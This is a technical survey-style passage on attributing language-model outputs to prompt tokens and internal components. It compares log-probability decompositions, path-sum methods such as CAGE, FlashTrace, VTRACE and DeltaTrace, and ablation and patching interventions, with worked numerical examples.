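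Saving the answer as token IDs is safer than saving it as text. Converting the IDs to text and back can produce different tokens, especially where the answer meets the prompt, because a space is often part of the next word's token. The analyst would then be explaining a sequence that the model never generated. Comparing the summed log-probabilities with the total recorded during generation catches most such mistakes, as long as both totals exclude the effect of sampling settings such as temperature.

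The log-probability of "Paris" covers every output that begins with "Paris", including "Paris is a large city". If the question is why the model gave "Paris" as its complete answer, the sum should also include the end-of-output token as its final step.

### Context words and spans of several tokens

When a context word consists of several tokens, Oh and Schuler subtract all the tokens' contributions at once instead of adding their ΔLP values.

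Predicted words and context words need different treatment because each predicted token has its own softmax, while the pieces of a context word contribute to the same one. Suppose the two components in the earlier example, which each add 2 to the predicted token's logit, are instead two pieces of one context word. Adding their separate ΔLP values would give the word 0.314 bits, but subtracting both pieces together lowers the log probability by 0.974 bits, so the word would appear less important only because the tokenizer had split it.

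When both the context word and the answer have several tokens, the analyst adds the logit contributions of the context word's tokens at each output step and measures one ΔLP for that step. The analyst then adds the ΔLPs over all the steps.

Oh and Schuler count this flexibility as an advantage over attention weights and gradient norms, which they describe as defined for single tokens. That is true of the norms, but gradients themselves add over output tokens, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Only taking the norm of each gradient breaks this additivity.

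Their coreference test uses the chain rule to score each earlier word by its total ΔLP over the whole phrase that mentions a person or thing. For phrases built around a singular common noun, the highest-scoring word belonged to an earlier mention 43.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the part-of-speech baseline. For plural proper nouns the figures were 70.7% and 57.3%, but for possessive pronouns ΔLP did worse than the baseline, at 23.3% compared with 36.5%.

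Adding contributions over a phrase gives all its words equal weight. In "the old bridge", a context word can have a large total contribution because it helps predict "the", even though "the" does little to identify the bridge. This may have lowered the scores for noun phrases. It can't explain the poor results for personal pronouns, because the model usually predicts them in a single step.

### Why raw logits do not add up to a log-probability

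Each token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of that step's normaliser, $Z_t$, which is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Over an answer,

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_t \text{logit}_{y_t}-\sum_t\log Z_t$$

The softmax normaliser differs from step to step, and every component affects it. If a component adds 1 to every logit at each of 30 steps, it adds 30 to the summed logits of the output tokens but nothing to their log-probability. These errors accumulate over a long answer instead of averaging out.

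Some methods nevertheless combine logits. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, study how one prompt token changes the credit that another receives. To explain a response from Google's Gemma 3, they apply AttnLRP to the predicted token's logit at each step, for up to 100 steps, and average the results:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\phi_i^{(t)}$$

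Dividing by $n$ doesn't change how the prompt tokens rank. But the scores explain the average logit, so a prompt token can score higher by raising the logits of all tokens together. Chen and colleagues found that AttnLRP usually ranked tokens in the wrong direction when explaining GPT-2's raw logits. AttnLRP may work better on Gemma's logits, but Baniecki and colleagues describe their language-model analysis as a showcase of a few prompts and say a rigorous comparison would need faithfulness tests.

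Explaining the centred logit at every step would remove the shared shift, but the total would not be a log-probability, and it would give too much weight to predictions that were nearly certain anyway. Suppose a term adds 1 to the predicted token's logit and nothing to the others. A sum of logits counts this contribution as nearly the same whether the token has a probability of 0.5 or 0.99. Yet subtracting the term lowers the token's log-probability by 0.89 bits in the first case and by 0.025 bits, about 36 times less, in the second.

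In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems by explaining the log-probability of the sequence, including the normalisers. They tested whether the words that influence a model's answer to a multiple-choice question also influence the explanation it writes afterwards. They scored the question's tokens once for the answer and once for the explanation, then compared the two sets of scores. The resulting collection covers over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models.

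They scored the tokens with LIME and layer integrated gradients. LIME masks random sets of tokens and fits a simple linear model to the resulting log-probabilities. Layer integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Because gradients add, applying layer integrated gradients to the whole sequence gives the same result as applying it to each output token and summing. Scoring the whole sequence at once takes less computation, but it doesn't show the separate scores for each output token.

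For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of commonsense questions, the answer's scores and the explanation's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients. Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to write explanations whose scores matched those of the answer. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions, but not from one scoring method to the other. Even when two methods both explain the sequence log-probability, they can disagree about which words produced it.

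### Comparing two answers

When one compares two answers, the normalisers cancel at the first token where the answers differ, because the model has read the same text in both cases and so produces the same logits. The difference in log-probability at that token is therefore a logit difference, which splits exactly by component. At later tokens the model has read different texts, so the normalisers differ and no longer cancel.

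The table gives an example with natural logarithms, where answers A and B differ from their first token onwards.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the first token | 3 | 2 |
| Log of the normaliser | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Logit of the second token | 6 | 4 |
| Log of the normaliser | 8 | 4.2 |
| Sum of the logits | 9 | 6 |
| Log-probability of the answer | −2.5 | −1.7 |

At the first token, A leads by 1 in both logits and log-probability. Over the whole answer, A leads by 3 in logits, but B is more than twice as likely because A's second token has much stronger competition from other tokens.

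To compare two complete answers, A and B, the analyst can run the model once on each, compute a term's ΔLP for both, and subtract one from the other. If a context word has a ΔLP of 3 bits for A and 1 bit for B, subtracting its contribution at every step divides the odds of A over B by 4. Any tokens the answers share at the start cancel out.

Researchers often explain only one token. Rana, for example, projected onto the first token of the forbidden word. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) test their method on 2,000 questions by explaining the first token of each answer. For the question of where photosynthesis mainly takes place, the answer is "leaves", and they check whether the method finds the relevant sentence in a paragraph that also contains part of an unrelated story.

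This is reasonable if the first token settles the answer, but it fails if the plausible answers share a first token. For example, if the candidates are "New York" and "New Jersey", contributions to the first token can explain only why the answer starts with "New". The second token determines which state it is.

### Length, tokenisation and easy endings

Each additional token lowers an answer's log-probability or leaves it unchanged, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. A common correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, but this can favour an answer for having a predictable ending.

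Suppose one answer is a single token with a probability of 0.4. Another has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.99 and 0.99, because the first piece of the word almost determines the rest. The single-token answer is about twice as likely, with a log-probability of −1.32 bits against −2.35. But the longer answer has the higher average per token, at −0.78 bits against −1.32, because its last two tokens barely change the total log-probability but triple the number of tokens it is divided by.

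Averaging over tokens also makes contributions depend on the answer's length. If a context word contributes 3 bits to the first token of each answer and nothing afterwards, its average contribution is 3 bits for a one-token answer and 1 bit for a three-token answer, although its total is 3 bits in both. Within a single answer, averaging divides all the scores by the same number, so their order doesn't change. The sum is better for comparing how much a word affected the probability of each whole answer.

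The sum also makes it easier to compare models with different tokenizers. If one model splits a name into two tokens and another into four, each sum still covers the whole name. An analyst who needs a rate can divide the sum by the number of words or characters, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

When the end of a word is easy to predict, each prompt word usually has a ΔLP near zero for it. Most of the support tends to come from the earlier part of the word, which is another reason to show the answer's own tokens next to the prompt's. Low scores for every prompt word do not prove that the prompt was irrelevant to the ending, because several words may each support it strongly enough that removing any one of them changes little.

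### When steps cancel or accumulate

A context word can strongly affect individual output tokens but have a small total contribution, because its positive and negative contributions cancel in the sum. In this example, with contributions in bits, context word A strongly supports the first output token and opposes the second.

| Context word | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
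| A | 3.0 | −2.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

B ranks above A by the sum, although A had by far the largest effect on any single token. Small contributions can also add up over a long output. A word that adds 0.05 bits to each of 100 tokens, perhaps by setting the tone, contributes 5 bits in total, which is more than the contribution of a word that adds 3 bits to the one date the reader cares about. Admoni and colleagues scored explanations of up to 400 tokens, so some of what they measured probably concerns ordinary wording rather than the reasons given.

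The remedy is to keep the scores for each step in a grid, with one row per context word and one column per output token, and to add only the columns relevant to the question. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately also shows whether a small sum is the result of large effects canceling out.

HETA prevents cancellation by using scores that are never negative. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the score of input token $i$ is

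$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_{t=1}^{n} M_t(i)\,\frac{S_t(i)+I_t(i)}{2}$$

Here $M$ is the token's share of the information that attention carries towards the prediction. $S$ measures how sharply the log-probability curves as the token's embedding changes. $I$ measures how much masking the token changes the predicted distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. $S$ and $I$ each have a weight of one half here, as in the experiments, but the method allows other weights.

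Pramanik and colleagues name the joint log-probability of the answer as the target, but these scores don't add up to it or to a change in it. They also don't show whether a token supported or opposed the answer. The divergence can be large even when the answer's probability stays the same. Suppose the answer is the first of three candidates, and masking a token changes their probabilities from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.6 bits, but the answer's log-probability has not changed.

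The prompt's total share also shrinks as the answer grows, because the shares $M$ add up to one over all the tokens before the prediction, including the earlier answer tokens.

HETA scored 0.81 on a test of multi-token answers, averaged over four models, while the best older method scored 0.63. Without the factor $M$, HETA scored 0.64, so nearly all of its lead depends on that factor. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of answer tokens. HETA is suited to finding which parts of a prompt an answer was sensitive to, but ΔLP better measures whether those parts made the answer more or less likely.

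### Averaging over replacements for a prompt token

ΔLP subtracts a token's contribution while leaving the rest of the computation as it was. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead compare the response's probability with what it would be if one prompt token were unknown. They keep the response $r$ fixed, feeding its tokens back to the model, and define the score of the prompt token at position $\mu$ as

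$$A_\mu=\log\frac{p(r\mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_{v} b(v)\,p(r\mid \text{prompt with } v \text{ at } \mu)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The weight $b(v)$ is the probability that token $v$ belongs at that position, given the prompt on both sides. A language model doesn't output this directly, because it predicts each token only from the text before it. By Bayes' rule, $b(v)$ is the probability of $v$ given the preceding text times the probability of the following text given $v$, divided by the sum of these products over all candidate tokens.

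Each replacement goes through the whole model, so the score includes changes in attention and neuron activations that ΔLP leaves out. Computing the score in full requires a run for every token in the vocabulary at every prompt position.

The chain rule also splits this score by output token, but the weights have to change from one output token to the next. Suppose only two input tokens fit the position, the real one and an alternative, each with a weight of 0.5. The response's two output tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 with the real input token, and 0.2 and 0.1 with the alternative. The whole response then has a probability of 0.4 with the real token and 0.21 on average over both input tokens, so the score is 0.93 bits.

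At the first step, the average probability is 0.5, and the score is 0.68 bits. The first response token makes the real prompt token more likely, so its weight rises to 0.8. The average probability at the second step is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, and the score is 0.25 bits. The two scores sum to 0.93 bits. Keeping the original weights at the second step would incorrectly give 0.74 bits for that step and a total of 1.42 bits.

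The score also can't exceed $\log(1/b)$, because the average includes the real token with its own weight $b$. In the example the limit is 1 bit. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 99% certain, its score can't exceed 0.015 bits, however much the response depends on that token.

This may explain a pattern that Shilpika and colleagues found when they tested eight small models on seven prompts. The label "Question", a single token, scored high. "Passage", which the tokenizers split in two, scored lower, as did "Sentence" in the one model whose tokenizer split it. When one piece of a word is visible, the other is often easy to guess. The solution is again to treat the pieces together, but averaging over two positions squares the number of candidates.

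One of their examples shows why scores for each step are useful here too. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a passage about the Cassini space probe, labeled "Passage", and asked when the probe was launched. The model gave the correct year, 1997, but then wrote "The sentence is a simple declarative sentence with a" before the response broke off. The second half of "Passage" received a negative score, meaning that other tokens, especially the ending of "Sentence", would have made the response more likely. When they changed the label to "Sentence", the response became more coherent.

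Shilpika and colleagues suggest that the passage-and-question format was rare in the model's training data. Another possible explanation is that the response includes a remark about "the sentence", which is more likely when the prompt begins with "Sentence". If so, the negative score comes mainly from that remark rather than the year. Splitting the score by output token would show which part of the response it came from.

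## Prompt influence that passes through generated tokens

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and much of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through that reasoning. Suppose a prompt describes 3 boxes with 4 apples each, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then answers "12". The answer's log-probability is conditioned on the reasoning, and the model can copy "12" from there, so the "3" and "4" in the prompt may get almost no credit for the answer.

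This causes no difficulty if the analyst wants to explain the whole response as a fixed text, because the chain-rule sum covers every output token. The prompt's numbers get credit at the steps where the model wrote the reasoning. For example, the "4" might contribute 5 bits to the reasoning and 0.1 bits to the answer, for a total of 5.1. Neither figure is quite right for explaining why the answer was 12, because the 0.1 omits the effect the "4" had through the reasoning, and the 5.1 includes support for wording that didn't affect the answer.

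In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a chain of variable assignments through a text. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the attribution for the answer rose from about 80% to over 90%. The proportion of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the prompt by attribution fell from 26% to below 10%. This pilot study used only one example, but the effect is expected because the answer depends most directly on the reasoning just before it.

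### Summing over paths

One solution is to trace the answer's credit back to the reasoning, and then trace the reasoning's credit back to the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this with a method called CAGE. It can start from any method that scores how much each earlier token contributed to a generated token:

1. Put the scores in a table, with a row for each generated token and a column for each token of the prompt and response.
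2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each row by its total, so that it adds up to one.
4. Follow every path from the output back to the prompt, multiply the shares along each path, and add up the results for each prompt token.

For step 4, let $A$ be the table of shares, made square by adding a row of zeros for each prompt token. Then $A^2$ contains the totals for all two-step paths, $A^3$ those for three-step paths, and so on. The series ends because every token depends only on earlier ones, and its sum is

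$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The table shows the shares for a prompt of two tokens and a response of two tokens.

| | Prompt token 1 | Prompt token 2 | First generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Second generated token | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The direct scores for the second generated token are 0 for prompt token 1, 0.2 for prompt token 2 and 0.8 for the first generated token. The first generated token's 0.8 is then divided between the prompt tokens, with 0.9 of it going to prompt token 1 and 0.1 to prompt token 2. Prompt token 1 gets a total of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and prompt token 2 gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. These totals add up to one because the whole 0.8 is divided between the prompt tokens.

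Walker and Ewetz give a matrix formula and a formula for a single output token. The matrix formula is safer to implement because the single-token formula, read literally, includes only paths that pass through at most one generated token. To explain an output of several tokens, they add the corresponding rows. In their experiments, they score whole sentences instead of individual tokens to reduce computation.

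### What the path totals leave out

Dropping negative scores hides which tokens counted against the prediction. If one prompt token scores 3 and another scores −2.9, the first gets all the credit even though the second nearly cancels it. Walker and Ewetz drop negative scores because, when passed along many paths, they can change sign repeatedly, cancel each other or grow very large.

Dividing each row by its total removes the log-probability units. Suppose two prompt tokens contribute 9 bits and 1 bit to a number in the reasoning, and 0.009 and 0.001 bits to a comma. Both rows become 0.9 and 0.1. If the comma and the number have equal shares in the answer, the prompt tokens receive as much credit through the comma as through the number, although the prompt had almost no effect on the comma.

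The totals also don't guarantee a causal effect. Multiplying the shares along a path assumes that the feature of a token explained by the earlier part of the path is the same feature the next token relied on. For example, an instruction to write numbers as words may get most of the credit for "twelve" appearing in the reasoning instead of "12". If the answer uses only the number's value, it would have been the same without the instruction, but CAGE still passes credit back to the instruction. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

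One of Walker and Ewetz's own examples is hard to interpret for this reason. They gave a model five facts, asked it to list three, and used CAGE to explain the second and third facts it listed. Within the prompt, CAGE gave credit to those two facts and to the one the model had listed first. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it has already listed. But CAGE would give the same credit if the first item had helped only by setting the format of the list.

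### Tracing long reasoning in a few passes

A full table takes a lot of computation when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens, because most methods have to explain each generated token separately. The method of Pan and colleagues, FlashTrace, explains a whole span at once. At each layer, it adds up the residual stream vectors of the span's tokens to get $Y$. For each source token, it adds up what an attention head writes from that source to all positions in the span to get $Z$. The source's score is

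$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert Y\rVert_1 - \lVert Y-Z\rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score measures how much smaller $Y$ becomes without the source's contribution.

This is fast because FlashTrace can add up the attention weights a source receives from the span and multiply the source's value vector by the total, instead of handling every pair of tokens separately.

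The first pass divides credit for the answer between the prompt and the reasoning tokens. The second divides credit for the reasoning tokens, weighting each by the credit it received in the first. Suppose the first pass gives 0.1 of the credit to the prompt and 0.9 to the reasoning, and the second gives 40% of its credit to the prompt. The prompt's total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The remaining 0.54 stays with the reasoning unless the analyst runs more passes, and Pan and colleagues usually stop after the second.

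FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds on a 5,000-token response to a 100-token prompt. Information Flow Routes, the fastest older method in the comparison, took over 38 minutes. The tests used five GPUs with a total of 400 GB of memory.

FlashTrace's scores are never negative and don't involve the unembedding vectors, so they don't distinguish support for the answer from anything else a token adds to the stream. Summing the vectors over a span can also hide effects. For example, a source that writes (1, 0) at one position and (−1, 0) at another gets no credit, because the two contributions cancel.

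### Path sums for images and text

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, apply path sums to models that take images as well as text, and treat each patch of an image as a token. Their method, VTRACE, scores a pair of tokens by how closely what the earlier token writes through attention matches the direction of everything attention writes at the later position. It first subtracts the average of what tokens of the same kind, image or text, write. This leaves what is specific to each token. It then drops negative scores and computes

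$$(I-W)^{-1} - I$$

where $W$ is the matrix of scores. This equals $W(I-W)^{-1}$, the same sum over paths as in CAGE.

CAGE makes each generated token's shares add up to one, but VTRACE divides the whole matrix by its largest entry, so its path totals can grow with the number of paths. If every token had a score of 0.01 for every later token, the path total between two tokens 1,000 positions apart would be about 207. In a long response, early tokens could therefore score highly just because more paths start from them. VTRACE has a setting that reduces the weight of longer paths, but Yuan and colleagues leave it off by default.

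To compare image patches with words, VTRACE measures how far the log-probability of the fixed response falls when the image, the text or both are masked. Suppose it falls by 6 nats without the image, 4 without the text and 8 without either. Averaging over the two orders of removal gives the image 5 and the text 3. VTRACE then rescales the patch scores so that they make up five eighths of the total. The split between image and text therefore comes from measured changes in the response's probability, but the ranking of patches and of words still depends on the path sums.

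With an eight-billion-parameter model, VTRACE took a median of 0.26 seconds to explain a full response. At about 3,000 tokens, it used 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP.

### How much following the paths helps

Researchers usually test these methods by masking parts of the prompt, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measuring how quickly the probability of the original response falls. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better.

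Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with adding up direct scores, using four models, three datasets, five ways of scoring the tokens and two versions of the deletion test. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% to 16% depending on the group of tests, but the margins varied a lot. For Qwen3-8B with scores from masking one sentence at a time, CAGE reduced the area from 0.305 to 0.230 on MorehopQA, a dataset of multi-step questions. With another scoring method on a different dataset, it reduced the area only from 0.185 to 0.184.

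CAGE was also tested on maths problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, to check whether the relevant ones got credit. It did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. But this test counts a sentence as found only if its share of the credit is close to an equal share, so it favours methods that spread credit evenly, whether or not the sentences mattered equally.

The evidence for FlashTrace's second pass is weaker. On MorehopQA, the area was 0.127 with only the first pass, 0.128 with the second and 0.133 with two more. A related measure, which also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the sizes of the effects, improved slightly with the second pass, from 0.209 to 0.205. Pan and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but their figures don't support this. The second pass moves credit from the reasoning to the prompt, but the basic deletion test depends only on the ranking of the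 prompt tokens, which may hardly change.

Tracing every reasoning token separately, instead of in spans, reduced the area to 0.116 but took 11.2 seconds per example instead of 0.72. Tracing in spans is therefore a fair approximation, though about 10% worse on this test.

Path sums made a much larger difference for VTRACE. In one photograph, the patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct score, 51st when Yuan and colleagues followed only the strongest path, and 2nd when they included every path. Across their tests of images and text together, removing the path sums increased the area under the deletion curve, where smaller is better, from 0.187 to 0.273. When they restored masked tokens instead, where a larger area is better, removing the path sums reduced the area from 0.610 to 0.470. Information Flow Routes, which doesn't trace credit through the reasoning, averages about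 0.54 in their main results. So the path sums may partly compensate for weak direct scores.

Tracing in steps can help even when the scores don't depend on the model's computation. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an AI agent's output back through a conversation one turn at a time, which recovered more of the correct source turns than scoring all the earlier turns directly. Tracing in steps also helped a retrieval method that uses only the text, raising its recall from 58.5 to 80.7 on one dataset and from 39.8 to 76.5 on another. Finding the right sources may therefore show only that the method followed the logic of the conversation.

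Some researchers also use path scores in training. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* builds a graph from attention weights to decide which response tokens should get the most credit in reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues did the same with VTRACE scores, giving extra weight to the top 40% of response tokens. The average result on eight benchmarks was 65.3, compared with 64.0 for training that weighted all tokens equally. This suggests that the scores are useful, but it is only weak evidence that they divide the credit correctly.

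### Dividing a measured change in log-probability

DeltaTrace, published in October 2026, keeps the signs and the log-probability units. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, run the model on the original prompt and on a reference prompt in which an end-of-sequence token replaces every token they want to explain. The response stays the same in both runs. They then divide the difference in its log-probability,

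$$\Delta F = \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y\mid x_{\text{ref}})$$

among the replaced tokens. The scores add up to $\Delta F$, and a negative score means that the token opposed the response. The score of a sentence is the sum of its tokens' scores.

To divide the difference, DeltaTrace works backwards through the model and replaces each nonlinear function's slope with its average slope between the two runs. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −1 in the reference run and 2 in the original run, so its output rises from 0 to 2. The average slope is 2/3. If token A accounts for +4 of the change in input and token B for −1, A gets 2.67 and B gets −0.67, which add up to the output's change of 2. The ordinary slope in the original run is 1, which would give them 4 and −1, a total of 3.

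When both factors of a product change, DeltaTrace divides their joint effect equally between them. If an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, their product rises by 2.2. DeltaTrace attributes 1.2 of this to the change in the weight (0.6 times the average value, 2) and 1 to the change in the value (2 times the average weight, 0.5). Tokens therefore get credit for changing where heads attend, which methods that freeze attention weights leave out.

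Masking all the tokens together measures their total effect, but the division of that total among the tokens still depends on these conventions and on the choice of reference. Each token's score is its share of the total, rather than the effect of masking that token alone. For example, if two sentences state the same fact, masking either one may change little, but masking both causes a large fall, which is divided between their scores.

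When the target is the whole response, DeltaTrace needs no path sums over generated tokens, because $\Delta F$ already includes the prompt's effect on the reasoning. If the target is only the final answer, the score includes prompt information carried in the internal vectors at the reasoning tokens, since these vectors differ between the runs, but the written "12" remains in both runs.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on 13 tasks, using Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace had the smallest area under the deletion curve on ten of the tasks. The table shows some of the results.

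| Task | Information Flow Routes | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MorehopQA | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Finding eight values for one key | 0.205 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Finding the values of eight keys | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

This test suits DeltaTrace especially well because it masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token DeltaTrace uses and measures the log-probability of the full response, which is the quantity DeltaTrace splits into contributions. FlashTrace starts from the final answer instead.

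How well the methods find known evidence depends heavily on the test's set-up. In a variable-tracking task with three chains of assignments, Pan and colleagues found about 70% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of FlashTrace's ranking, compared with 14% for Information Flow Routes and 21% for AttnLRP. Liang and colleagues ran the task again but ranked only the tokens in the passage itself. They found 72% for FlashTrace, 81% for Information Flow Routes, 83% for AttnLRP and 94% for DeltaTrace. In the earlier test, other parts of the prompt may have taken up places in the older methods' rankings, so FlashTrace's large lead over them was probably due mostly to the choice of tokens to rank.

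DeltaTrace uses two forward passes and one backward pass. On 16 examples, it took 11.4 seconds in total and its memory use peaked at 18.8 GB, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 GB for FlashTrace with two passes.

### Letting the model write a new response

All of these deletion tests keep the original response fixed. They don't check whether the model would still reach the same answer if it wrote a new response to the changed prompt. In that case, the probability of an answer $a$ is a sum over all the reasoning $r$ that the model might write:

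$$p(a\mid x) = \sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r)$$

A score for a fixed response applies to only one $r$. Suppose the prompt about the apples also says "Use multiplication". The model might multiply and get 12, add 4 three times and get 12, or misread the problem and add 3 and 4 to get 7. In each case, it copies the result into its answer.

| Prompt | Multiplies, gets 12 | Adds, gets 12 | Misreads, gets 7 | Probability of answering 12 |
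|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Without "Use multiplication" | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Without "each" | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.775 | 0.225 |

If the original response used multiplication, either deletion makes that response four times less likely, lowering its log probability by 2 bits. Neither deletion changes the probability of the answer given the reasoning already written. But when the model writes a new response, deleting "Use multiplication" doesn't affect the answer, while deleting "each" makes 12 four times less likely. Scoring only the original response can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

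Regenerating takes far more computation. Estimating a probability near 0.9 from 100 sampled responses gives a standard error of about 0.03. At 100 responses per sentence, testing each of 50 sentences in a prompt would take 5,000 new responses, each possibly thousands of tokens long. Always choosing the most likely token requires only one response per prompt, but a slight change in an early token can then lead to completely different reasoning. The analyst also needs a rule for whether answers such as "12" and "a dozen" count as the same.

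The same idea applies to a choice the model makes during its response. Liang and colleagues let the model continue freely after each choice, and define the credit for a choice as the average outcome after it minus the average outcome after the choices the model would normally make. They derive this as a possible extension to reinforcement learning but don't test it.

Scores for a fixed response are suited to finding which parts of the prompt supported the text the model wrote. To find out whether a different prompt would have changed the answer, the analyst has to regenerate it. The analyst can reduce the computation by using the fixed-response scores to choose a few prompt sentences to change.

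## Testing contributions by intervention

An analyst can test a component by changing its output and running the rest of the model with that change. The effect on the prediction often differs from the component's contribution in the split, sometimes by a lot. The difference usually has an identifiable cause, such as a later component that cancels the first one's output or makes up for its loss.

### Direct and total effects

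Suppose head A adds 5 to the target token's logit. Head B, in a later layer, reads what A wrote and subtracts 4. Direct logit attribution correctly gives A a contribution of 5 and B a contribution of −4. But if the analyst deletes A and reruns the model, B has nothing to read and writes nothing, so the logit falls by only 1.

A's direct effect is 5, the amount that reaches the logit without passing through later components. Its indirect effect, through B, is −4, so its total effect is 1. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) sets out these definitions for language models.

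Unlike contributions, total effects don't add up. Deleting head B alone raises the logit by 4, so B's total effect is −4. The other head's total effect is 1, so the two sum to −3. But deleting both heads lowers the logit by 1, so their joint effect is 1.

A total effect of 1 can also arise if B writes nothing while A is present but adds 4 when A is missing.

| | A's contribution | B's contribution | B's contribution once A is deleted | Fall from deleting A | Fall from deleting both |
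|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B erases A | 5 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B backs up A | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

If head B erases head A's output, the two heads together hardly affect the prediction. If B backs up A, the two together affect it a great deal, although removing A alone changes it little. We can distinguish these cases by deleting both heads or by checking how B's contribution changes when A is deleted, but not from the effect of deleting A on the prediction alone.

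### What to put in a component's place

Deleting a component means replacing its output, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. It corresponds most closely to direct logit attribution, but it relies on zero being a neutral value. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt, later components may depend on that vector as they would on a bias, and removing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

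Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps the part of the output that is constant across prompts and removes the part that is specific to each prompt. The method assumes that the average contains no information about the task, which is false if every prompt in the set involves the same task. The average may also be a vector that no real prompt produces, for example when a head writes one of two very different vectors.

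Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt, usually an unrelated one. The component did produce this vector, but it may not fit the rest of the run, and it brings in information from the other prompt. Results therefore vary with the prompt drawn. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternatives and still found individual results noisy.

Suppose a head contributes 5 to the target's logit on the prompt being explained, 4 on average and 3 on a randomly drawn prompt. With everything else held fixed, zero ablation lowers the logit by 5, mean ablation by 1 and resample ablation by 2. All three results are correct. They differ because most of the head's contribution does not depend on the particular prompt, and only zero ablation removes that part.

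Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. Analysts often choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The capital of Italy is" instead of "The capital of France is", and measure how far the copied vector moves the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". This assumes the prompts are alike in every other way that matters. A component that detects a question about capitals behaves the same way in both runs, so patching assigns it no contribution.

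Path patching passes a component's changed output only to chosen later components, while the others receive the original. If the only destination is the logits and everything else stays fixed, it measures the component's direct effect. If the destination is a later head, it shows whether the component's influence passes through that head. Wang and colleagues tested this for the name movers in GPT-2 Small. A model has far too many paths to test them all, so the analyst has to guess which ones are worth testing.

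### Erasure

The example of a head that writes 5 and another that cancels 4 of it is close to something found in a real model. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied GELU-4L, a four-layer model in the style of GPT-2. They tracked how much of each component's output remained in the stream as it passed through the layers, using the projection ratio

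$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

where $b$ is what the component wrote and $a$ is the stream at a later point. A ratio of 1 means that the output is still fully present, and 0 means that it has gone.

For head 2 in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the first two layers, then fell almost to 0 at the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to head 2, and together they removed about 91% of its output (the median over 300 text samples). To check that the six heads were responding to head 2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 2's output from the stream the six heads used to compute their values, and changed nothing else. After the block, 91% of head 2's output remained, compared with 12% in the normal run.

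To measure the effect on attribution, they took the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens at each position in 30 samples of training text. They compared the first head's contribution to this difference with the part of the six heads' contribution that came from reading the first head's output. The correlation was −0.70, and on average the six heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

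Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts meant to mislead an analyst. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model scores "bottom" 1.07 higher than "top", and attribution assigns the first-layer head a substantial contribution towards "bottom". But this contribution hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, so the head evidently favours "bottom" whatever the text is about. The large contributions of four other heads changed a lot under the same test.

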